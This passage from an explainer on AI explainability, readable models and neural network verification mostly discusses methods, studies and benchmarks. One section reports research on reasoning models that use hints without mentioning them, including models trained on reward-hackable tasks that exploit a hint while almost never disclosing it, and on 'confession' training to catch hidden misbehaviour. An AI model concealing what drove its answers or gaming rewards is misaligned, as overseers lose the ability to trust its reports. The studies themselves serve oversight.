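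Methods that list features without scoring them can also fail. Anchors, by LIME's inventors, looks for a few features that settle the output, so that the others hardly matter. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) reports a check of these lists by logical proof, on models made of many decision trees. The list left out something that could change the output in 3.0% of cases on one lending data set, but in 80.5% to 99.7% of cases on four others. The test was strict, because it required the list to guarantee the output, while Anchors is designed to give only a high probability. It also counted impossible combinations of inputs. Marques-Silva notes that later work, which excluded some impossible inputs, had less negative results.

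### Explanations of the model or of the world?

Some explanations are correct about the model but mislead people about the illness or debt it predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) discusses a disease that is linked to blood pressure but not to age, where blood pressure also rises with age. Suppose the disease raises blood pressure by 10 points and each year of age raises it by half a point. A good model will subtract half a point per year of age from the blood pressure reading, so that what remains reflects the disease. Age then gets a substantial negative weight, although the disease is equally common at every age.

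Haufe and colleagues call age a suppressor variable here, and report that LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations all assign importance to such variables. A doctor who knows that age has nothing to do with the disease might see the explanation and reject a model that works well. It is hard to call this a failure of the method, since the model does use age. But people want explanations largely so that experts can check a model against what they know, and this check can suggest an error where there is none.

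Counterfactual explanations are easier to check, because anyone can run the model on the altered input. But they can still omit the reason that matters. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman she would have got the loan with a higher income, a longer job history and a smaller request, but not that she would also have got it if she were a man. Both statements are true of the model, and the bank chooses which to give.

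### Language models' accounts of themselves

A language model can explain its own answer in words. The explanation takes almost no effort to get, but it is another output of the same model, and training does not necessarily make it an accurate account of the process that produced the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), using models that write out their working before answering. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had almost certainly used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks where a hint led to a wrong answer that earned full marks. The models learned to use the hint more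 than 99% of the time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

The hint test catches omissions only when the researchers already know what influenced the answer. It is also becoming less useful, because newer models less often fall for such hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead asked whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They used 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar questions, such as two patients who differ in one or two respects. Five language models, four of which were also among the 18, acted as predictors. They saw a model's answer to one question and guessed its answer to the other, both with and without its explanation. The measure is

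gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, eliminating about 35% of their mistakes (9.55/27.5). This reduction ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models.

Most of this benefit does not depend on a model's knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. Part of the gain also came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect the answer to change too often. Still, self-explanations had a small but consistent advantage, so they do seem to contain some information that another model's explanations lack.

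For between 5.8% and 15.1% of question pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although the count can include pairs that the predictors would have got wrong anyway. They describe two kinds of failure that match errors of commission and omission:

- **Spurious attribution** means giving a reason that did not drive the answer. In a dilemma about a self-driving car, GPT-5.2 let the car continue and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.
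- **Critical omission** means leaving out something that did affect the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a person's income without mentioning race or marital status, but its prediction changed when those details did.

The average gain was 43% on questions about diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas, where several small models' explanations made prediction worse. Self-explanations were therefore least informative on the questions where someone might most want to check for bias. But the study found no general tendency for explanations to hide the use of sex, race or age. In the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when the pairs differed in education or occupation.

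Developers can also train models to report their own faults. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had a model write a separate "confession" after each answer, and rewarded the confession only for honesty. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. The method is promising for detecting broken instructions and shortcuts. It is less likely to detect invented facts, because a model that gives a wrong birthday for lack of the right one will still lack it when it confesses.

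### Do explanations help people notice errors?

In the best-known success, LIME's inventors deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed its results to 27 students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The fault was visible in the pictures, and everyone already knew that snow in the background doesn't make an animal a wolf.

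Explanations reveal errors less readily when the model reads medical images. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with respiratory failure, with help from a model. Some clinicians saw a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the model. Without the model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

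| Help from the model | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The biased model's heat maps highlighted irrelevant areas, which should have warned the clinicians. Showing them the heat maps restored only about two points of the lost accuracy, and this difference was not statistically significant. The clinicians worked on written cases online, so they may have been less careful than with real patients, but the result is strong evidence against relying on heat maps as a safeguard.

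Explanations can make wrong answers more persuasive. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Kim and colleagues (2025) found the same with a language model's answers in an experiment with 308 people. But participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the answer came with sources.

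Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) offer a reason for the mixed results. In five experiments, a total of 731 people tried to find the way out of a maze with an AI system's help. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice when the maze was hard and the explanation made the advice much easier to check. A heat map over a lung, unlike a highlighted route through a maze, still leaves the doctor to work out whether the diagnosis is right. By the same reasoning, a source that a reader can open should help more than a list of scores, though neither would reveal a fact that the answer left out.

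### What EU law requires

European law gives people a right to some explanation. In case C-203/22 (February 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a contract because an automated credit check rated her too risky. The EU's Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles such a person to learn, in concise and intelligible terms, which of their data the system used and how it used them to reach the result. It may be enough for the company to explain how far different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation), but not to hand over a complex formula. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much to disclose. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that certain high-risk AI systems played in a decision,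 and of the decision's main elements. Under the Act as passed in 2024, this article applies from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest. These rights can help someone discover that a company used the wrong income figure, but neither requires the company to show that its model is accurate.

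## Can we use models simple enough to read?

For data in tables, such as medical or credit records, a readable model can often predict almost as well as standard inscrutable ones, although the newest inscrutable models are now clearly ahead. By reading such models, people have found dangerous errors that test scores could not show. But someone still has to notice that a rule is wrong, and may not be able to tell from the rule what the data left out. For images and free text, models described as readable usually depend on features that a neural network has learned.

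### Rudin's argument

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is the best-known case for readable models. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that accuracy always requires complexity. She finds that logistic regression often does about as well as a neural network when the data are structured and properly prepared and the features are meaningful, such as age or number of previous arrests.

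She draws on her own work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed data set, performance varied by at most 1% between algorithms. Because her team could interpret the results, they found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about its origin. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin also argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model on every input, people could use the explanation and throw the model away. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which one. Even close agreement can mislead. A model might predict arrests from age and criminal history, and a second model might imitate it using race, which is correlated with both. The second model would then suggest that race drove a prediction when the first model never used it.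 (This argument is aimed at explanations that imitate a whole model, not at counterfactual ones.)

A second model built to explain the first can also fail. If an explanation looks odd, the fault may lie in either model, so someone has to troubleshoot both.

Complicated models are also easier to misuse. COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). With only three entries per form, about 3% would.

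Rudin describes a model that needs only three. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
- The person has more than three previous offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, a short rule had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses 130 factors. This shows that so many factors were unnecessary, but not that a short rule can match a neural network, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin herself thinks people could read COMPAS if the company published it.

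### How to build a readable model

The three-line rule looks like something a police officer might have made up, but an algorithm called CORELS learned it from data. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Older algorithms for rule lists and decision trees add one condition at a time, choosing the one that helps most at that step. Rudin says they may use 200 conditions where five would do.

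CORELS instead proves that no other list scores better. It doesn't have to check every list, because it can rule out many at once. Suppose the best list so far has a total of 0.35. Any list with more than 35 rules must do worse, even if it makes no mistakes. The algorithm can also rule out every list whose first few rules misclassify more than 35% of the cases. On the Broward County data, the search took less than a minute. The proof only covers the training data and the chosen λ, so it doesn't guarantee that the list will work for new people.

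A similar method builds optimal decision trees. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. The optimal trees were much smaller than ordinary ones but slightly less accurate, and took about 100 times as long to train.

Scoring systems give people points and add them up, as doctors have long done by hand. One of Rudin's examples estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. It gives one point for two or more previous arrests, one point for an age of 18 to 24, minus one point for an age of 40 or over, and points for two other items about previous arrests. A 22-year-old with two previous arrests and no other points scores 2, for an estimated risk of 73.1%. The formula is the same as the junk-mail filter's, with b = −1 and whole numbers as weights. The training algorithm has to search for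 good whole numbers directly, because rounding an ordinary model's weights tends to make it less accurate.

A generalised additive model is more flexible. It replaces each weight with a curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here p is the probability of the outcome, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve that the algorithm fits to one feature. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. A person can read the model by looking at one graph per feature. A version called GA2M adds a term fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for each of a few pairs of features, and people can view each of these terms as a heat map.

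### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s study that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a method that produced readable rules had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

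The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The model had no feature for this care, so it treated asthma itself as lowering the risk of death. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent home asthma patients who urgently needed treatment, which would be an error of omission. Testing the model on held-out records would not have revealed the danger, because the asthma patients in those records had received the same care.

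The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the data and retraining, but they decided against using the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

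Caruana and colleagues later fitted a GA2M to records of 14,199 patients from the same project. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two inscrutable models. The model starts from a score of about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If a patient has both and nothing else changes the score, the total is about −0.85 and the risk is about 30%.

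The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. A doctor can repair the model by setting that graph to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other graphs. The doctor has to use medical knowledge to decide how much to raise it, because the records contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care. The repair might even lower the model's score on held-out records, because asthma is linked to lower risk in those records too.

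Two other graphs looked suspicious because chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, probably because these patients received earlier or more aggressive care. Nobody had recognised this in the 1990s. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, AAAS's summary of a talk by Caruana, the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, which is the kind of unseen error the researchers had worried about.

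Whether such a pattern is an error depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unrepaired model works well for a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen under normal care. It becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

### Rashomon sets

Rudin uses the Rashomon set to explain why a simple model might match a complicated one. This set contains all models whose accuracy is close to the best model's. If the best model is right 85% of the time and we accept a loss of one percentage point, the set contains every model that is right at least 84% of the time.

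With limited data, more than one model usually fits about equally well, which also causes underspecification. Rudin suspects that the set of accurate models is often large, because very different algorithms tend to perform similarly on the same data. If the set contains many models that make different predictions, simpler functions can probably approximate some of them, and may be accurate enough to belong to the set too.

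The argument makes a simple and accurate model likely, but does not prove that one exists for any particular problem. The model may also be hard to find, and a simple model in the set may not be safe. In the made-up example of the symptom and the blood test, an algorithm that searched for the shortest accurate rule could return either the model that used only the symptom or the one that used only the test. Because both models are readable, a doctor would see which one the algorithm had returned and could ask for the other.

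### Recent comparisons

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues support Rudin in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024). They compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

A larger benchmark is less favourable. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, selected 51 data sets from 1,053 candidates and ranked models by Elo rating, the system used in chess. A model rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91% of data sets. The additive model in the ranking is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a descendant of GA2M and the best of the readable methods that Billa and colleagues tested.

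Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, published a ranking of 99 entries on this benchmark in autumn 2026. The expected win rates below follow from the ratings:

| Model | Type | Elo rating | Expected win rate against the EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Pretrained network | 1,957 | 99% |
| LightGBM | Many combined decision trees | 1,368 | 70% |
| XGBoost | Many combined decision trees | 1,336 | 66% |
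| EBM | Readable additive model | 1,220 | |
| Linear model | Readable | 949 | 17% |

Kumo-Tabular has already learned from many other tables and makes predictions for a new one without further training. For each data set, the testers tuned the settings of the other models in the table.

A win rate doesn't measure how large the difference is, but the ranking also estimates how much the best method for each data set would reduce a model's error. On average the reduction is 21% for the EBM, 18% for LightGBM and 4% for Kumo-Tabular. The EBM is therefore not far behind the combined trees that were standard when Rudin wrote, but it is further behind the new pretrained networks. LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 65% of the data sets that require sorting cases into categories, but on about 88% of those that require predicting a number.

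The simplest models can do much worse. *XNNTab* (2025) compared XGBoost with logistic regression and single decision trees on seven data sets, using the average F1 score across categories. XGBoost beat the better of the two readable models by 1.5 to 4.2 points on five data sets, and by about 10 and 19 points on the other two. Interactions among many features may be one reason, since an additive model cannot represent them. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says additive models lose accuracy when such interactions dominate, but remain competitive with neural networks on small tables.

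Rudin could object that a benchmark uses fixed data, so it cannot measure the benefit of reading a model, correcting the data and training again. Most of the benefit in her New York project came from that process. The two approaches can also be combined. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pretrained network that produces the curves of an additive model. People can read the curves even though they cannot read the network.

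### What readers can miss

A readable model can reveal some gaps in the data. In the pneumonia model, the heart-rate graph had a strange shape, and Caruana and colleagues found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The hospitals had apparently treated those rates as normal and entered them as zero. But the model has no graph for a feature that nobody recorded, such as the care that asthma patients received. The asthma pattern stood out only because doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous. With a less familiar condition, they might have mistaken the same pattern for a discovery.

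The curves also do not show causes. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature can change the graphs for the others. In their model, the risk of death jumps at ages 67 and 86, and they could not tell whether the jumps came from retirement, from how doctors treat very old patients, or from chance.

People must also have time to read the model. Caruana and colleagues built a second model that used 3,956 features to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms, too many for experts to check carefully. The researchers suggest sorting the terms by importance, but a dangerous rule about a rare condition could end up near the bottom of the list. People may not check even a short rule. The students in the flight simulation often failed to check gauges they knew were accurate.

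### Images and text

A short list of rules about single pixels would be useless for recognising a tumour, because no pixel means anything by itself. Rudin proposes networks that compare parts of an image with examples from the training data. Given a photo of a bird, such a network might find that the head resembles that of one clay-coloured sparrow and the throat resembles that of another. It then adds up the similarities to choose a species. These comparisons are the actual basis of the decision, and Rudin reports that the networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from.

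But the network also learns what counts as similar. A doctor could see that it had matched a shadow on a lung to one in an earlier case, but not whether it had compared their shape, their brightness or the marks of the scanner. *XNNTab* has the same weakness with tables. Its network comes close to XGBoost on most of the seven data sets, and its developers call it interpretable, but it relies on learned features, which people can mislabel.

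Explanation methods have done poorly at revealing unexpected signals in images, so Rudin seems too optimistic in claiming that a readable model, or even an unreadable one with an explanation, would have prevented shortcuts like the one in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network. Readable models can handle some free-text tasks, such as sorting junk mail by counting words, but no rule short enough to read can write a summary of a patient's history.

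### Is accuracy worth more than readability?

When the readable model is less accurate, someone has to decide whether being able to read it is worth the lost accuracy. The philosopher Alex John London argues that patients care more about whether something works than about whether their doctor knows why, which is close to the view that tested reliability is enough. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because less accurate models can lead to deaths.

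*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) replies that accuracy helps patients only if doctors use the model's output well. Suppose 100 patients are ill. An inscrutable model flags 90 of them, but doctors act on only 70% of its warnings, so 63 patients get treatment. A readable model flags 85, and doctors act on 80% of its warnings, so 68 get treatment. The paper cites research in which people were more likely to reject advice from an algorithm they found opaque. It concludes that always preferring accuracy could also be a lethal prejudice.

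These numbers are made up, and Hatherley and colleagues cite no trial in which a less accurate but readable model led to better health. Readability could also make doctors trust a model when it is wrong, as explanations have done in some experiments. In 2023 Hatherley and colleagues could fairly say there was little evidence that accurate AI systems helped patients. The Swedish MASAI trial has since provided some evidence, without anyone having to read the model's rule.

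The pneumonia case is a stronger reply to London. The neural networks were more accurate on the available records, but those records could not show what would happen to asthma patients if hospitals sent them home. A higher score was therefore weak evidence that the networks would save more lives. This problem arises whenever doctors' past decisions have affected the outcomes in the data, as they often have.

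Rudin proposes two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would forbid a black box whenever a readable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A hospital could then see how much accuracy it would give up by choosing a model that its doctors could check and correct.

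## What can be proved about a trained model?

A computer can sometimes prove that a trained network never gives a forbidden output for any input in a stated range. The proof covers untested inputs, and people can rely on it without understanding the network. In 2026 verifiers proved narrow properties of a network with 138 million parameters, but proofs about language models are far more limited. A proof guarantees only what its specification states, and the people who write the specification can leave out important cases.

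### Specifications and verifiers

A specification is a precise statement of what a model's outputs must satisfy for every input in a stated range. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual form:

for every x in X, Φ(x) is not in S

Here Φ is the network, X is the set of inputs and S is the set of unsafe outputs. For a scan that shows a tumour, X might contain every image that differs from the scan by at most 1% in the brightness of each pixel, and S might contain every output except "tumour". If the statement is true, no change that small can make the network miss this tumour. Testing can't establish this, because there are far too many such images to try them all.

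A verifier is a program that tries to decide whether a network meets a specification. It is sound if it never certifies a false statement, and complete if it always reaches a decision, given enough time. A program that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless. A verifier can show that a statement is false with a counterexample, an input in X whose output is in S. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

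### A worked example

This small network has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The specification is that y never exceeds 1. This is true because y is the distance between a and b, but a verifier has to prove it from the formula.

The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest values each quantity could have. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, both ReLUs lie between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. This bound is sound but too loose to prove the specification, because interval arithmetic does not account for how the two terms are related: they cannot both be 1.

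Splitting the problem into cases solves this. If a is at least b, the second term is zero and y = a − b, which is at most 1. If a is less than b, the first term is zero and y = b − a, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the specification holds.

A verifier that splits on every ReLU is complete, because the network is linear within each case and linear problems are easy to solve. But n units can produce up to 2^n cases, so a network with 300 units, which is tiny by modern standards, could have about 2 × 10^90 cases.

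### Solvers and bounds

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids most of the splitting. It treats the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables and searches for a counterexample:

1. It writes the network's sums, the input range and the unsafe output as linear equations and inequalities, ignoring for now whether each ReLU's output matches its input.
2. It looks for a solution with the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear problems. If there is none, there is no counterexample and the specification holds.
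3. If there is a solution, it checks the ReLUs. For the network above it might find a = b = 0.5 with ReLU outputs of 0.6 each, which add up to an unsafe 1.2. But both outputs should be zero.
4. It repairs one mismatched ReLU at a time and solves again. Only if the same ReLU keeps going wrong does it split the problem into two cases.

Marabou, its successor, works on the same principle and handles more kinds of network.

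The leading verifiers now rely mainly on bound propagation, which is looser but much faster. They replace each ReLU whose sign is uncertain with a straight line above it and another below it. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. In the example this gives

y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

Because a and b cancel, the verifier proves the specification without splitting. Larger networks usually need both techniques. Suppose we add a third term, ReLU(a + b − 1). The true maximum is still 1, but the linear bound is no longer tight:

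| Method | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 3 |
| Linear bounds | 2 |
| Linear bounds, splitting on the sign of a − b | 1.5 |
| Linear bounds, splitting on the sign of a + b − 1 as well | 1 |

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with splitting in this way. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU, and the tool adjusts these slopes (the α in its name) to make the final bound as tight as possible. The β stands for extra weights that build the condition for each case, such as a ≥ b, into the bounds. It runs on graphics chips, which can process many cases at once. NeuralSAT, another verifier, also uses a technique from logic solvers. When it rules out a case, it records the combination of choices responsible and skips other cases that contain the same combination.

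### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 units in six layers, five inputs that describe the two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. Some of the ten original specifications rule out errors of omission. For example, if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not report that the way is clear. Another specification rules out an error of commission: the network must report that the way is clear if the other aircraft is far enough away.

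In the original experiments, proofs took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools decided all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem. The specification held in 139 problems and failed in the other 47.

α,β-CROWN came first in 2026. It had already won four years in a row by 2024, according to *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024). In the main part of the 2026 competition it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Second place went to Vibecheck, which solved 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

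The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the tasks:

| Network's task | Parameters | Property | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying a small drone | 275 | The controller keeps the drone stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The advisory suits the situation | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Labelling images (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small changes do not alter the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
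| Predicting power flows in a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Predictions stay close to physical and safety limits | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Labelling images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes do not alter the label | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Managing databases and video streams | 33,000 to 37 million | Errors stay small, or larger inputs give larger outputs | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Labelling images (VGG-16) | 138 million | Changes to chosen pixels do not alter the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |

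How hard a model is to verify depends on its architecture and the problems chosen, as well as its size. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters as VGG-16, yet 77 of their problems remained undecided. They contain attention layers, which multiply varying quantities together and are harder to bound than ReLUs. The problems also differ in difficulty. The transformer task excluded the easiest ones, whereas some VGG-16 problems allowed only a single pixel to change.

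Most of the image specifications concern local robustness, which means that the label stays the same for every image close to a given one. Ladner and colleagues give figures for a network trained to be robust, which labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of all the images, α,β-CROWN proved that the label would stay correct if each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, changed by up to 2. The tool ran out of time on another 6.6%. That leaves at least 10.9% that the network labelled correctly but would mislabel after some barely visible change.

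Researchers could calculate these percentages because they knew the correct labels. For a new patient's scan, a proof of local robustness shows that small changes to the image would not alter the diagnosis, but it does not show that the diagnosis is right. If the network has missed a tumour, the proof may show only that the network would miss the same tumour in every similar image.

### Wrong proofs

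Verifiers can have bugs too. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one result that the organisers penalised as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such result, Vibecheck had none and NeuralSAT had 94. Agate had 955, which its developer blamed partly on a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

The competition's organisers can easily reject a false counterexample by running the network, but a false proof is harder to detect. They usually accept a proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT received credit for proving all 200 vision transformer problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. Earlier searches had already removed most of the problems that had counterexamples, so a tool that claimed false proofs would rarely be caught on this task. ACT received ten penalties on other tasks. Its vision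 transformer result may be a real advance, but the competition's results aren't enough to establish that.

Some tasks include problems with known answers to test for such mistakes. Researchers have also begun to make verifiers record each proof so that a second, simpler program can check it. Ladner and colleagues describe making these records compulsory as a longer-term goal.

Many proofs also ignore rounding. They treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds at every step, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A network whose exact output is just below a safety limit may therefore exceed it on a hospital's computer. In 2026 the organisers standardised the software they used to check counterexamples, which makes the results repeatable, but they acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on how a computer does the arithmetic.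 One remedy is to include rounding in the verifier's bounds, which the French tool PyRAT can do.

### Language models

Language models are hard to verify partly because they have so many possible inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces, there are about 10^47 texts of ten pieces. A verifier that could only run the model and look at its outputs might have to try all of them, because any text it skipped could be a counterexample. The paper therefore recommends proving properties over sets of texts whose structure a verifier can exploit, such as all texts that follow a certain pattern.

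Another idea is to rule out sudden jumps by limiting how much a model's output can change when its input changes. But the limits for successive layers multiply. If each of 50 layers could enlarge a difference by a factor of 1.5, the guaranteed limit for the whole model would be a factor of about 640 million, which is too large to be useful. Tighter limits would also prevent the attention layers from focusing sharply on one part of a text, which, according to the paper, some tasks require.

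Researchers can prove properties of parts of a language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes findings about how attention behaves on one input and proves bounds that hold for every nearby input. The bounds cover the first two layers of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, and the second layer of a larger version. The main GPT-2 tests used five sample inputs. Such bounds could support an explanation of a mechanism, but they don't show that the model's answers are true.

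A more practical approach is to verify a small network that works alongside a language model. In one competition task, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. One version recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and another deals with medical questions. For each sentence, the researchers generated variants with the same meaning and drew a box around the resulting lists of numbers. The specification requires the network to classify every point in the box the same way, and it held for 418 of 1,080 boxes.

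Neither a counterexample nor a proof establishes how the system will treat real sentences. A counterexample may be a point that corresponds to no sentence, and a proof doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box. The proof also covers only the small network, not the language model that produces its input.

### Provable explanations

Verifiers can also explain individual decisions. A set of features is a sufficient reason for a prediction if every input with the same values for those features gets the same prediction. Checking this is an ordinary verification problem, in which X contains every input with those values and S contains every other prediction. A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any feature from it would make it insufficient.

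Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a high income and also has either a steady job or savings. It refuses an applicant who has none of the three. The possible reasons are:

| Facts held fixed | Could the applicant still get the loan? | Sufficient reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | No | Yes |
| No steady job | Yes, with a high income and savings | No |
| No savings | Yes, with a high income and a steady job | No |
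| No steady job and no savings | No | Yes |

Low income is one minimal sufficient reason for the refusal, and the lack of both a job and savings is another. If the lender reports only the low income, its explanation is true, but the applicant may earn more, apply again and be refused for the other reason. To get the loan, this applicant must change both income and job, or both income and savings. Either option changes something in both minimal reasons. Marques-Silva describes a theorem showing that this always holds, so a complete list of minimal reasons determines all the minimal changes that would alter the decision, and vice versa.

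A verifier can find one minimal reason without checking every set. It starts with all the features fixed and tries to release them one at a time, keeping a feature fixed only if releasing it would break the guarantee. In the loan example, if it releases income first, the refusal is still certain. It then cannot release the job or the savings, so it reports those two. If it had started with the job and the savings, it would have reported low income. With 100 features, this takes 100 checks instead of one for each of the 2^100 possible sets.

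This method, like interventional Shapley values, would expose the danger in the made-up diagnostic model that relied only on whether a doctor had ordered a blood test. A verifier would report the doctor's order as the single minimal reason for flagging a patient.

Provable reasons can also be useful for models that people can read. The usual way to explain a decision tree's prediction is to list the conditions on the path that led to it. In a published tree that an algorithm had optimised for size and accuracy, Marques-Silva found that six of the eight paths tested at least one feature that was not needed to guarantee the prediction. One path tested five features, although two were enough. In a list of rules, a rule applies only if none of the earlier ones did, so its own conditions may not be enough to guarantee the prediction. Marques-Silva concludes that even simple models need explanations.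 This is partly a dispute about words, since he grants that unnecessary features do not make an explanation incorrect, and a person who can follow a whole tree could find the shorter reason unaided. His point matters more for the large, deep trees that some organisations use.

In 2023 he reported efficient methods for decision trees, rule lists and models made of many trees, but not for neural networks. In 2025 Bassan, Elboher and colleagues made progress on networks by first searching for a reason in a much smaller network, built so that any sufficient reason for it is also sufficient for the original. If the search fails, they enlarge the small network and try again. Faster verifiers help too, because every step is a verification problem. Since a change in 2026, the competition's specification format can also express properties that compare several runs of a network or several networks.

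### How hard are these problems?

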